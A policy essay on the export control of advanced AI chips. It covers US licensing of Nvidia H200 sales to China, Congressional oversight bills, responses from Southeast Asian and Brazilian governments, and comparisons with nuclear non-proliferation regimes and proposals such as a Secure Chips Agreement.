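Washington approved far more chips than Chinese companies received.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to export to China | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Reached Chinese customers | About 10,000 each for several large internet companies |

The first two figures cover Nvidia and AMD chips and come from records Mast released, as reported in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The other two are Reuters figures for the H200 alone. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of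 alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

Beijing was the main obstacle. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July, although there were more licensed buyers. The first chips arrived in August under Chinese import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. This restriction may help explain the stock in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland but counts as China under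 American export rules.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That comes to $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips reportedly in stock in Hong Kong, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia did not count most of those chips as sales in that quarter, or the stock was smaller than reported. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. The halt was the company's decision and did not repeal the January rule.

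### Whose discretion?

Congress began trying to limit the president's freedom to approve such sales before the rule appeared. On 19 December 2025 Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would require the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's H20. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compares this to how Congress oversees arms sales. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the committee approved a chip licensing bill by 42 votes to 2 in January.

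David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill. ArcaMax reports that he endorsed a post complaining that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". In a speech reported in the Ripon Society's *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race* (2026), Mast said that Congress normally had no business telling chip companies where to sell, but that AI chips were essential to American "military dominance". At a hearing in January he had warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

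By 8 December 2026 the House's annual defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Together these acts would limit exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and Congress was on course to pass them within days. The two sides disagree about which branch of the American government should decide on exports. Neither has proposed giving that decision to an international body, and both argue mainly about who will lead in AI.

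### The Affiliates Rule

Entity List restrictions have traditionally not covered a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiaries, so the company could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations. An exporter selling to an unlisted Chinese firm would therefore have to find out who owned it.

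The rule had been in force for about six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China, as reported in Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025). A year later, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, a listed company's unlisted subsidiaries therefore remain outside the restrictions unless another control applies to them.

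The notice gives no reason for the extension. But on the day it was due to appear, China's commerce ministry announced that it would keep its own export controls on 16 American organisations suspended for another two months. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the ministry said it was carrying out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also links the American extension to the truce. The matching dates make it fairly clear that both governments were using export controls as bargaining tools.

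### Can a government put a price on a danger?

Critics can object that a danger a government will accept in return for money or concessions was never a non-proliferation matter. A 25 per cent tariff on H200s does not make any weapons they help China build less dangerous, and if the chips would not help China build weapons, the United States had no non-proliferation reason to refuse them. Similarly, when BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, it did not claim that listed companies had stopped buying through subsidiaries.

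Nuclear suppliers also struck a bargain in 2008, when they opened trade with India in return for inspections and a continued moratorium on nuclear tests. Those concessions were meant to reduce the danger from the sale itself, but a payment to the US Treasury does not reduce it. Of the January conditions, only the screening of users serves the same purpose as India's concessions.

Defenders of discretion can accept the objection. The 2018 act lists many purposes, and a government pursuing technological leadership is not being inconsistent if it sells when selling seems to help. This reply is coherent, but it makes it harder for the United States to ask other governments for help. The United States wants Malaysia and Singapore to stop companies from passing chips on to China. Those governments have good reason to help keep weapons from spreading, but much less reason to give up business to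 protect an American lead or a bargaining position that Washington may trade away next year.

The record does not show that the United States would sell anything for the right price. BIS never opened case-by-case review to Nvidia's best chips. In the week Nvidia announced its halt, BIS also issued the remote-access rule. Technopolis News reported that the investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, several times what the company would have earned from a year of H200 sales to China at the October rate. On the other hand, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Officials don't usually do that when they think a mistaken sale is worse than a mistaken refusal.

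Defenders also reply that conditional sales bring in revenue and keep the buyer dependent. The revenue so far looks small. If the tariff applied to the full price of the $2.4 billion in chips Nvidia sold in its October quarter, it raised about $600 million, less than the federal government spends in an hour. Nvidia kept much more and can spend some of it on research, but it told investors to expect no such sales in the next quarter.

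Exports create dependence only if the buyer is willing to depend on the seller, and the importing state can refuse what an exporter chooses to sell. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that even before the January rule appeared, Sacks had complained that China was "rejecting" the H200. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware.

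Chips also give the seller less leverage over a buyer than the reactor fuel that President Ford wanted to sell instead of enrichment plants. A power station uses up its fuel, but a data centre keeps working for years on the chips it already has, although it gradually falls behind.

Chinese laboratories still want American hardware. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. An export lawyer suggested that the training may have taken place in data centres abroad. If so, Chinese companies depended on American chips they had obtained without a licence, and the United States could not set conditions on their use.

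## The case for equal access to technology

Most countries make neither reactors nor advanced chips, so they encounter export controls as buyers. Many of their governments claim a right to equal access to technology for peaceful use. Few deny that suppliers may guard against weapons programmes, but many object that a handful of exporting countries decide among themselves whom to trust, change the conditions without asking anyone else, and keep the best technology for themselves and their allies.

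### What Article IV promises

The claim to equal access is strongest for nuclear energy, because Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every state has joined, puts it in a binding text. The article's first paragraph preserves an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy that the parties already have, rather than creating a new one. Under the second paragraph, parties able to help must also cooperate in developing nuclear energy elsewhere, "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world".

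The longest dispute over Article IV concerns enrichment. Iran and many developing countries hold that a party may run any part of the fuel cycle as long as it accepts inspection, because the treaty doesn't exclude any part. American officials have often read the article more narrowly, arguing that the right holds only for a state that keeps its promise not to seek weapons, and that an enrichment plant with no believable civilian use is a reason to doubt that promise. They can also argue that the "fullest possible" exchange of technology does not mean an unlimited one.

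In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. Japan and Germany would have kept their plants, while newcomers would have had to buy fuel from abroad. The proposal would have divided the non-nuclear-weapon states into two classes, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not do. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt the ban and in 2011 agreed on its present criteria for such sales instead.

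Iran is an awkward case for supporters of equal access. It hid its enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group revealed it in 2002, and in 2006 the Security Council demanded that it suspend enrichment. That record gave suppliers good reason to refuse it equipment. It is a weaker basis for American negotiators' 2025 demand that Iran give up enrichment altogether, since other parties to the treaty enrich uranium under inspection. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement that opened the way to American nuclear supplies. A government can evidently bargain away the option to enrich, but doing so does not mean it never had that option.

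The treaty's parties review it at a conference about every five years. They normally decide by consensus, which favours wording that both sides can accept. In 2010 they agreed to respect each country's choices about its fuel cycle and to remove "undue constraints" on nuclear trade that are inconsistent with the treaty. A supplier could agree to this without changing anything, because the text does not define an undue constraint.

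### India's charge of "nuclear apartheid"

After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Singh argued that the five recognised nuclear powers treated their own weapons as essential to their security while telling every other country to do without them. In his view, this division became permanent in 1995, when the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely.

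Singh's argument goes well beyond equal access, which covers only peaceful use. He claimed equality in weapons, and if that claim is sound, every state may build a bomb. India had a separate grievance about civilian technology. After its 1974 test, it had struggled to buy reactors, fuel and, as the dispute over the Cray computers showed, machines for scientific research. The word "apartheid" covered both complaints, although a person could accept the one about civilian technology without accepting the claim to weapons.

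The Nuclear Suppliers Group satisfied the second complaint on 6 September 2008, when it exempted India from the requirement of full-scope safeguards. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland had held out for tighter terms, including a guarantee that trade would stop if India tested a nuclear weapon again. After heavy American lobbying, they accepted a text that provides for consultations between members but does not cut off supply automatically.

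India's exemption ended one inequality but created another, because treaty members had renounced nuclear weapons to qualify for much the same trade. Pakistan, which was also outside the treaty and had also tested nuclear weapons in 1998, asked for similar treatment and did not get it. Critics also argued that imported fuel for India's power stations would leave more of its own scarce uranium for weapons. Supporters could answer that India had a much better record than Pakistan, where the scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network selling enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But that argument makes access depend on conduct, and equal access is hard to reconcile with letting only the suppliers judge that conduct.

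India then began joining the export control groups it had criticised. It entered the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018, and now applies their control lists to its own exports. It also applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but China objected that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that any exception should apply equally to all states outside the treaty. This record suggests that India had objected more to being a target of export controls than to the controls themselves.

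### The Non-Aligned Movement's complaints

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries that began as an alternative to the Cold War blocs, has argued for equal access at many treaty conferences. Its members complain of "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. They argue that all states should negotiate the rules on proliferation together, and that rules made by suppliers alone lack the authority of jointly negotiated ones.

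The movement accepts some refusals to sell. It has called for a complete ban on nuclear transfers to Israel, which has never joined the treaty. Its position is roughly that suppliers should apply the treaty's own terms, trading with states in good standing and refusing those outside it. India's exemption also breaks that rule, but India is a founding member of the movement, so the members find it difficult to condemn the exemption together.

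The buyers' most persuasive complaint is that suppliers kept changing the conditions after the buyers had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suppliers first decided to sell only when they were satisfied with the sale, and then added special criteria for enrichment and reprocessing. The buyers had no vote on either change. Suppliers can point to Iraq's secret programme, but that does little to explain why a state with a clean record should have no way to contest a refusal.

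### From reactors to computing

No treaty contains a promise about computers like the one in Article IV, so advocates of equal access to AI chips argue from more general principles. One is the sovereign equality of states, which the UN Charter makes the basis of the organisation. Another is the right to development. The Declaration on the Right to Development, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1986 by 146 votes to 1 (the United States), with eight abstentions, calls development an "inalienable human right" and asks states to cooperate in removing obstacles to it. The declaration gives this right to people and peoples, and governments invoke it on their behalf. How far either principle legally binds an exporter is a separate question.

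Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, applies both principles to American chip controls in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026). His argument has three steps:

1. A country without powerful chips cannot train competitive AI models or run them at scale, and AI is changing medicine, farming, finance and public administration.
2. The United States alone decides which countries may have the chips, and it can enforce the decision almost everywhere because chipmakers depend on American technology.
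3. A country that Washington puts in a lower class has no international forum in which to contest this, no right to an explanation and no appeal.

Kumar concludes that an executive order can in effect cancel the right to development. He objects to how the United States makes the controls, but does not deny that they may serve real security interests.

Kumar compares the three groups of countries in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which never fully took effect, with the two classes of state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chip rule was harder to defend in one respect, because non-nuclear-weapon states got Article IV in exchange for signing the treaty, whereas nobody negotiated with the middle group of chip buyers. BIS accepted public comments, but Kumar doubts that foreign governments could use them to challenge the basis of the classification. A government in the middle group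 could double its country's chip cap by agreeing to align its export controls with American standards. This resembles the nuclear bargain of technology in return for restraint, except that the United States wrote all the terms.

The first step of Kumar's argument is too broad, because it gives more support to a claim to use AI than to a claim to compete at the frontier. A hospital or a ministry of agriculture can use a model that someone else has trained, on a rented computer or a modest number of chips. Few countries would train leading models even if they could buy chips freely, because training is expensive and skilled staff are scarce. But relying on other countries' models carries its own risk. Foreign customers had no say when the Commerce Department's letters led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

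### China's campaign at the United Nations

China has done the most to turn the complaint about nuclear trade into a claim about technology in general. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses "in the context of international security". The Assembly expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. It urged states to promote peaceful cooperation without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations, and not to maintain restrictions that conflict with their commitments. It adopted a second resolution with the same title in 2022.

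The first resolution passed with the support of fewer than half of the UN's 193 members. More than fifty voted against it, including the United States and most of its allies, who saw it as an attack on the supplier groups. Many others abstained. The vote therefore shows considerable sympathy for the complaint, but not majority support for China's remedy.

China won much more support with a text that did not focus on restrictions. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their capacity to use AI. More than 140 countries sponsored it. The resolution favours a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI but does not oblige anyone to sell chips, which probably explains why the United States could accept it.

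The Chinese government's November 2025 white paper on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation treats stopping the spread of weapons and promoting the peaceful use of science as parts of one policy. China accepts export controls in principle and has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004. It opposes controls that, in its view, define national security too broadly in order to hold back other countries' development. China presents this position as the developing world's cause, and many developing countries agree with it. But China is also the main target of export controls on chips and would gain more than anyone else if suppliers dropped them.

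### Bargaining over the November rule

The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries but largely exempts American-owned data centres there, which gave several governments a direct reason to claim equal access. The four Southeast Asian governments among the five mostly bargained for access instead of claiming it as a right.

Singapore responded cautiously, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). In a joint statement, two ministries said they were asking American officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies and wanted legitimate companies to keep their access to advanced chips. They added that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to get round other countries' laws, including export controls. The government's reputation was at stake because Megaspeed, a cloud company headquartered in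 Singapore, had been accused of channelling more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, which it denies (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that the country was prepared for the rule and did not want to be a hub for passing American goods on to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. Ang also reports that Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in the year, as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI, and found unused server racks without the expensive processors. An official in Washington could see the empty racks as proof that chips were disappearing in Indonesia, while an Indonesian official could reply that the country had helped to investigate and still ended up on the list.

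#### Malaysia

Malaysia had gone further in helping the United States, using its own authority over what left the country to support an American policy. On 14 July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export, tranship or send through its territory any high-performance AI chip of American origin. The government said it would not let traders use Malaysia to evade controls.

Malaysia cooperated on smuggling by requiring permits for chips leaving the country, but the rule did not cover Chinese companies that rented computing power inside Malaysia.

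Malaysia had a lot to lose, with nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, still said operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to clarify the licence requirements and the rules on providing services to third parties. His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the United States had officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The rule took effect the day after he spoke, so companies had to comply while the Malaysian government was still seeking clarification.

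On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could be exported only to the United States, but not one that barred companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had told President Trump the same at a summit in Manila.

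The November rule concerns advanced chips going into Malaysia and who uses them there. Anwar described a different condition, but his statement is still useful evidence of what his government regards as its own business. He was willing to let an investor decide where its products went, which he compared to a Saudi company sending oil produced in Malaysia home for refining, but not to let one foreign government decide which other foreigners could invest. This claim to authority over Malaysia's own territory is easier to defend than a claim that someone must sell Malaysia chips. Anwar also acknowledged his weak position, saying that "we have no other choice" if the country wanted to advance its chip and electronics industries.

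#### Brazil

Brazil had a stronger complaint about being on the list at all. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no evidence of particular diversions in Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a large data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, planned for TikTok, the video app founded by the Chinese company ByteDance. If so, American officials imposed a licence requirement on the whole country because they were worried about a particular customer.

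The American licence requirement affects the state as well as companies. Brazil plans to spend about 1 billion reais expanding a national supercomputing centre for AI, which may need thousands of advanced processors. Queiroz points out that the rule makes no exception for public institutions, so even with the money and a chosen supplier, the government could still have to wait for a licence.

The exemption for American-owned data centres may help Brazil less than it appears to. *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump* (Galão, 2026) reports that President Trump said he intended to stop American companies from building data centres abroad and threatened to tax those that persisted. If he carried this out, Brazil would have trouble getting large data centres from American investors as well as Brazilian ones.

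Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reports that President Lula's government began by assessing the rule's impact. In the same month, Brazil asked the World Trade Organization to investigate American tariffs on its goods, but that request did not concern chips. Brazil had a forum with a procedure for tariff disputes, but Kumar finds no such forum for countries that the United States classifies as risky buyers.

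### China's own export controls

China's restrictions on its own exports weaken its case for equal access to other countries' technology. It refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for related magnets. The requirement applied to buyers everywhere, not just those in the United States. Suzuki soon had to suspend production of one of its car models in Japan for lack of parts.

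In October 2025 China announced much broader rules, which resembled the American foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods to a third country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the materials were for making the most advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. In November 2025 China suspended the October rules for a year under its trade truce with the United States. The suspension did not end the licensing that had begun in April.

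China's commerce ministry defends the controls as ordinary non-proliferation policy. It says they are not bans, that it will approve sales for civilian use, and that other countries license dual-use goods too. American officials say much the same about their chip controls. The timing suggests another motive, since China tightened its controls after American trade measures and relaxed them as part of a deal. A Japanese carmaker that cannot get magnets is in much the same position as a Brazilian data-centre company that cannot get chips, because both are waiting for a foreign official's approval though neither has done anything wrong.

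This inconsistency discredits China as an advocate more than it discredits equal access, since a government could consistently object to both American chip rules and Chinese rare-earth rules. But other countries that buy technology also have exports they may want to restrict. Indonesia has banned the export of raw nickel ore since 2020, so that companies will build smelters there instead of shipping the ore to China or Europe. Its defenders can argue that withholding a resource to help a poor country develop is different from withholding chips to keep a rich country ahead. That argument has some force, but it relies on a right to development and gives up the idea that the same rule should apply to every state.

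### Is there a right to something dangerous?

Even a consistent advocate of equal access has to explain why anyone should have a right to acquire a dangerous item. Equality before the law does not entitle every citizen to buy explosives. If chips can help a government or a terrorist group do great harm, a supplier may reasonably put other people's safety ahead of a customer's wish to buy.

Advocates can answer that they are asking for equal conditions, not for unconditional sale. A dealer in explosives may demand a permit from every customer, but should not sell freely to relatives and make everyone else apply. On this view, the November rule's licence requirement is less of a problem than its exemption for companies with American parents. A chip in a Malaysian data centre is equally useful to a Chinese laboratory whoever owns the building. BIS can enforce its rules more easily against an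 American parent, so it can fairly ask a Malaysian owner for additional guarantees, but this does not justify denying the exemption to a Malaysian owner whose guarantees are just as strong.

Another reply is that if a technology is too dangerous to share, its present owners should presumably limit their own use of it as well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least commits the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The American chip rules contain no comparable promise, and one of their declared aims is to keep the United States ahead. This reply exposes a double standard, but a government could remove it by restricting its own use, without selling the technology to anyone else.

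Advocates can also point out that chip controls prevent a lot of harmless activity. When goods have so many peaceful uses, it seems reasonable to expect the supplier to justify a refusal. The argument is weaker for larger orders, since a hospital does not need ten thousand chips, and the few customers who do are the ones that officials worry about.

Applying the same conditions to every country would still produce unequal results. A rule that refused chips to any country with a record of smuggling would affect some countries more than others, even if nobody intended it to. In Völkerrechtsblog, Kumar calls for published criteria, a role for the affected states in setting them, and a way to review decisions, but he concedes that this would be a new way of sorting countries and that technologically strong states would have the most influence over it.

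## The case for a negotiated agreement

Exporters and importers could also write the rules on dangerous technology together. Suppliers would give up some of their freedom to sell or refuse, and buyers would accept inspection. In return, buyers would get access on known terms that they helped set, and suppliers would get better evidence of how buyers use the goods. Supporters of this approach usually start with nuclear energy, where governments failed to reach a very ambitious agreement and then built a weaker one that has lasted.

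### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and the UN had just created a commission to work out how to control atomic energy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the main author of the American scheme, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. Countries would need its licence for peaceful nuclear work. Oppenheimer's group did not trust inspection alone because they thought an agency that only policed others would not know enough to recognise new threats (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

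Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946 and made it tougher. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, and no Security Council member could veto it, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The United States would guarantee to eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build a bomb, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes.

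Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons, and only then discuss how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto. Each side wanted the other to take the risk first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko wanted the United States to scrap those bombs before anyone could check on the Soviet Union, which was building its own.

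A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted "freedom to pursue its own policies" without outside control. This claim to sovereignty goes well beyond equal access, since it leaves no room for inspection. The commission approved Baruch's plan on 31 December 1946 with the Soviet Union abstaining, but by then neither the American nor the Soviet government expected anything to come of it.

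Oppenheimer later described the plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and thought Washington should have approached the Soviet leaders directly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, are less sure that better diplomacy would have helped. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, and warn against concluding much from the outcome of a single case. The episode does show that a government with a monopoly can seriously consider giving it up, though some officials supported the idea cynically.

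### A weaker agency that lasted

The United States tried secrecy instead. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the sharing of nuclear information even with Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb. According to *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023), American leaders wrongly believed that they could corner the world's uranium and that Soviet engineers were too backward to make a bomb soon. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952.

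In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers donate some of their bomb material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. His proposal led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957. Twelve countries negotiated the agency's terms: five with advanced nuclear programmes, four that supplied uranium or thorium, and three that wanted nuclear assistance (India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia). Buyers therefore helped write the rules, unlike in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

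The new agency was far less powerful than the authority Baruch had proposed. It owned no mines or plants, inspected only where the parties to a deal asked it to, and could not punish anyone. A country could still buy a reactor without accepting inspection if the seller was willing. The early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and inspection of a country's entire nuclear programme came only with the NPT.

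Sharing technology also had drawbacks. Summerscales lists India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons. But by settling for less, the founders got an agency that both superpowers joined and that could grow stronger later. Baruch's plan would have needed full trust in the system from its first day.

### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

Suppliers can also negotiate only among themselves, as the Western allies did in CoCom, their Cold War committee on trade with the Soviet bloc. CoCom's 17 members shared an enemy, and any member could block another's sale of a listed item. In November 1993 they began negotiating a successor, and two years later they agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI. They wanted to help Russia buy advanced technology, and Russia became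 a founding member of the arrangement.

Because the Wassenaar Arrangement included Russia, its members could no longer name an enemy, and its founding document states that it will not be directed "against any state or group of states". Members also lost the power to block one another's export licences. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese chipmaker that ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips, from the Dutch company ASML in 2018. The machine was on Wassenaar's list, but that did not oblige the Dutch government to refuse a licence, so American officials had to lobby against one.

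Adding a technology to the list can take up to three years and requires the agreement of all 42 members, who hold one plenary meeting a year. Russia has vetoed several additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Members have still agreed on small updates, and at their December 2025 meeting they revised their advice to companies, according to a chair's statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The deadlock mainly affects new technologies, for which a common rule would be most useful.

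### Parallel national controls

From 2024 several governments stopped waiting for Russia and adopted similar controls separately. An early target was quantum computers, which calculate with qubits that can represent combinations of 0 and 1. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects communications today. British rules that took effect in April 2024 cover machines with as few as 34 working qubits if their error rate is low enough. France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada chose the same minimum. In September 2024 the United States added its own controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools, and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent rules.

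CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* reports that Britain wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system", while Japan saw its controls as a supplement to that system. A set of official slides, *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, describes the European Commission's April 2025 recommendation on how to coordinate these national lists. Later that year the Commission put several of the disputed technologies on the EU's common list. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* says they include quantum computers, the cooling systems that keep them close to absolute zero, and machines for depositing very thin layers of material on chips. The Dutch industry body Holland High Tech, citing the Financial Times, says the Commission had not acted without international consensus since the 2022 invasion.

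Governments can evidently align their export controls without a treaty, but each exporting government still sets its controls at its own discretion. Buyers have no say in them, and any of the governments can drop its controls without consulting the others.

### What allies' laws allow

These governments also have fewer legal powers than the United States. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey by a Washington research institute, finds that all the main allies can put advanced chips and chipmaking machines on a national list. EU members, for example, can control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands used this power for chipmaking equipment in June 2023. Most of the other American tools have no real equivalent:

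- No ally has a meaningful version of the foreign direct product rule. When Japan tightened its controls on certain chemicals for South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries.
- The EU has no Entity List and has to use sanctions against particular companies. Japan's list covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.
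- Allies' end-use controls generally apply only to those same purposes, so officials cannot use them to stop a shipment because it will help a civilian Chinese factory make advanced chips.

Timing also matters. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September. Chinese companies used the gap to stock up. In June and July 2023, China imported $5 billion of such equipment, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

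CSIS doubts that weak laws fully explain the allies' hesitation, since Japan acted under a 1949 law that it could have used earlier. An ally may see less danger in a sale than the United States does, or care more about the lost business. The United States can sometimes override that judgement with the foreign direct product rule. A negotiated agreement would instead give each government a duty it had accepted.

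### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a nuclear-style bargain over chips, with two institutions that would support each other as the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty do. An International AI Agency would set standards for training the most powerful models, monitor compliance, and promote access to the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had not been found to comply with the agency's standards.

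A country that wanted 100,000 such chips for a national data centre would first have to regulate its own AI developers, for instance by requiring them to announce large training runs in advance, assess the risks, protect model weights from theft and submit finished models for testing. The agency would check whether the system worked, at first by comparing published documents and later by remote monitoring and perhaps inspections. The country could buy the chips once it passed, and if it failed, it could reform its system and try again.

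Belfield would build the agreement up in four phases:

1. Chip companies give each advanced chip an identity number and report every transfer to a registry. Reports from just six companies (Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. The last recorded holder becomes responsible for a chip that goes missing, and auditors visit sellers and data centres at random.
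3. New chips must have security features, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The scheme would not affect ordinary computers, because it would cover only about one in 400,000 chips. It could also start with few members, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These countries would have continuing influence by controlling access to new chips, because a buyer's chips become outdated within a few years.

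The table compares the proposal with the nuclear treaty.

| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|
| Article I: nuclear powers may not transfer weapons | No counterpart; security standards protect models from theft, but no clause bans giving one away |
| Article II: other states renounce nuclear weapons | Partial: members may not use advanced chips for excessively risky training runs |
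| Article III.1: inspection of peaceful nuclear activities | The agency's monitoring of AI development |
| Article III.2: nuclear exports only under safeguards | Large chip exports only to states that comply with the agency's standards |
| Article IV: a right to peaceful use, and exchange of technology | Partial: the agency promotes access and shared benefits, but states gain no right to buy |
| Articles V and VII: peaceful explosions; regional weapon-free zones | No counterpart |
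| Article VI: negotiations on disarmament | No counterpart |
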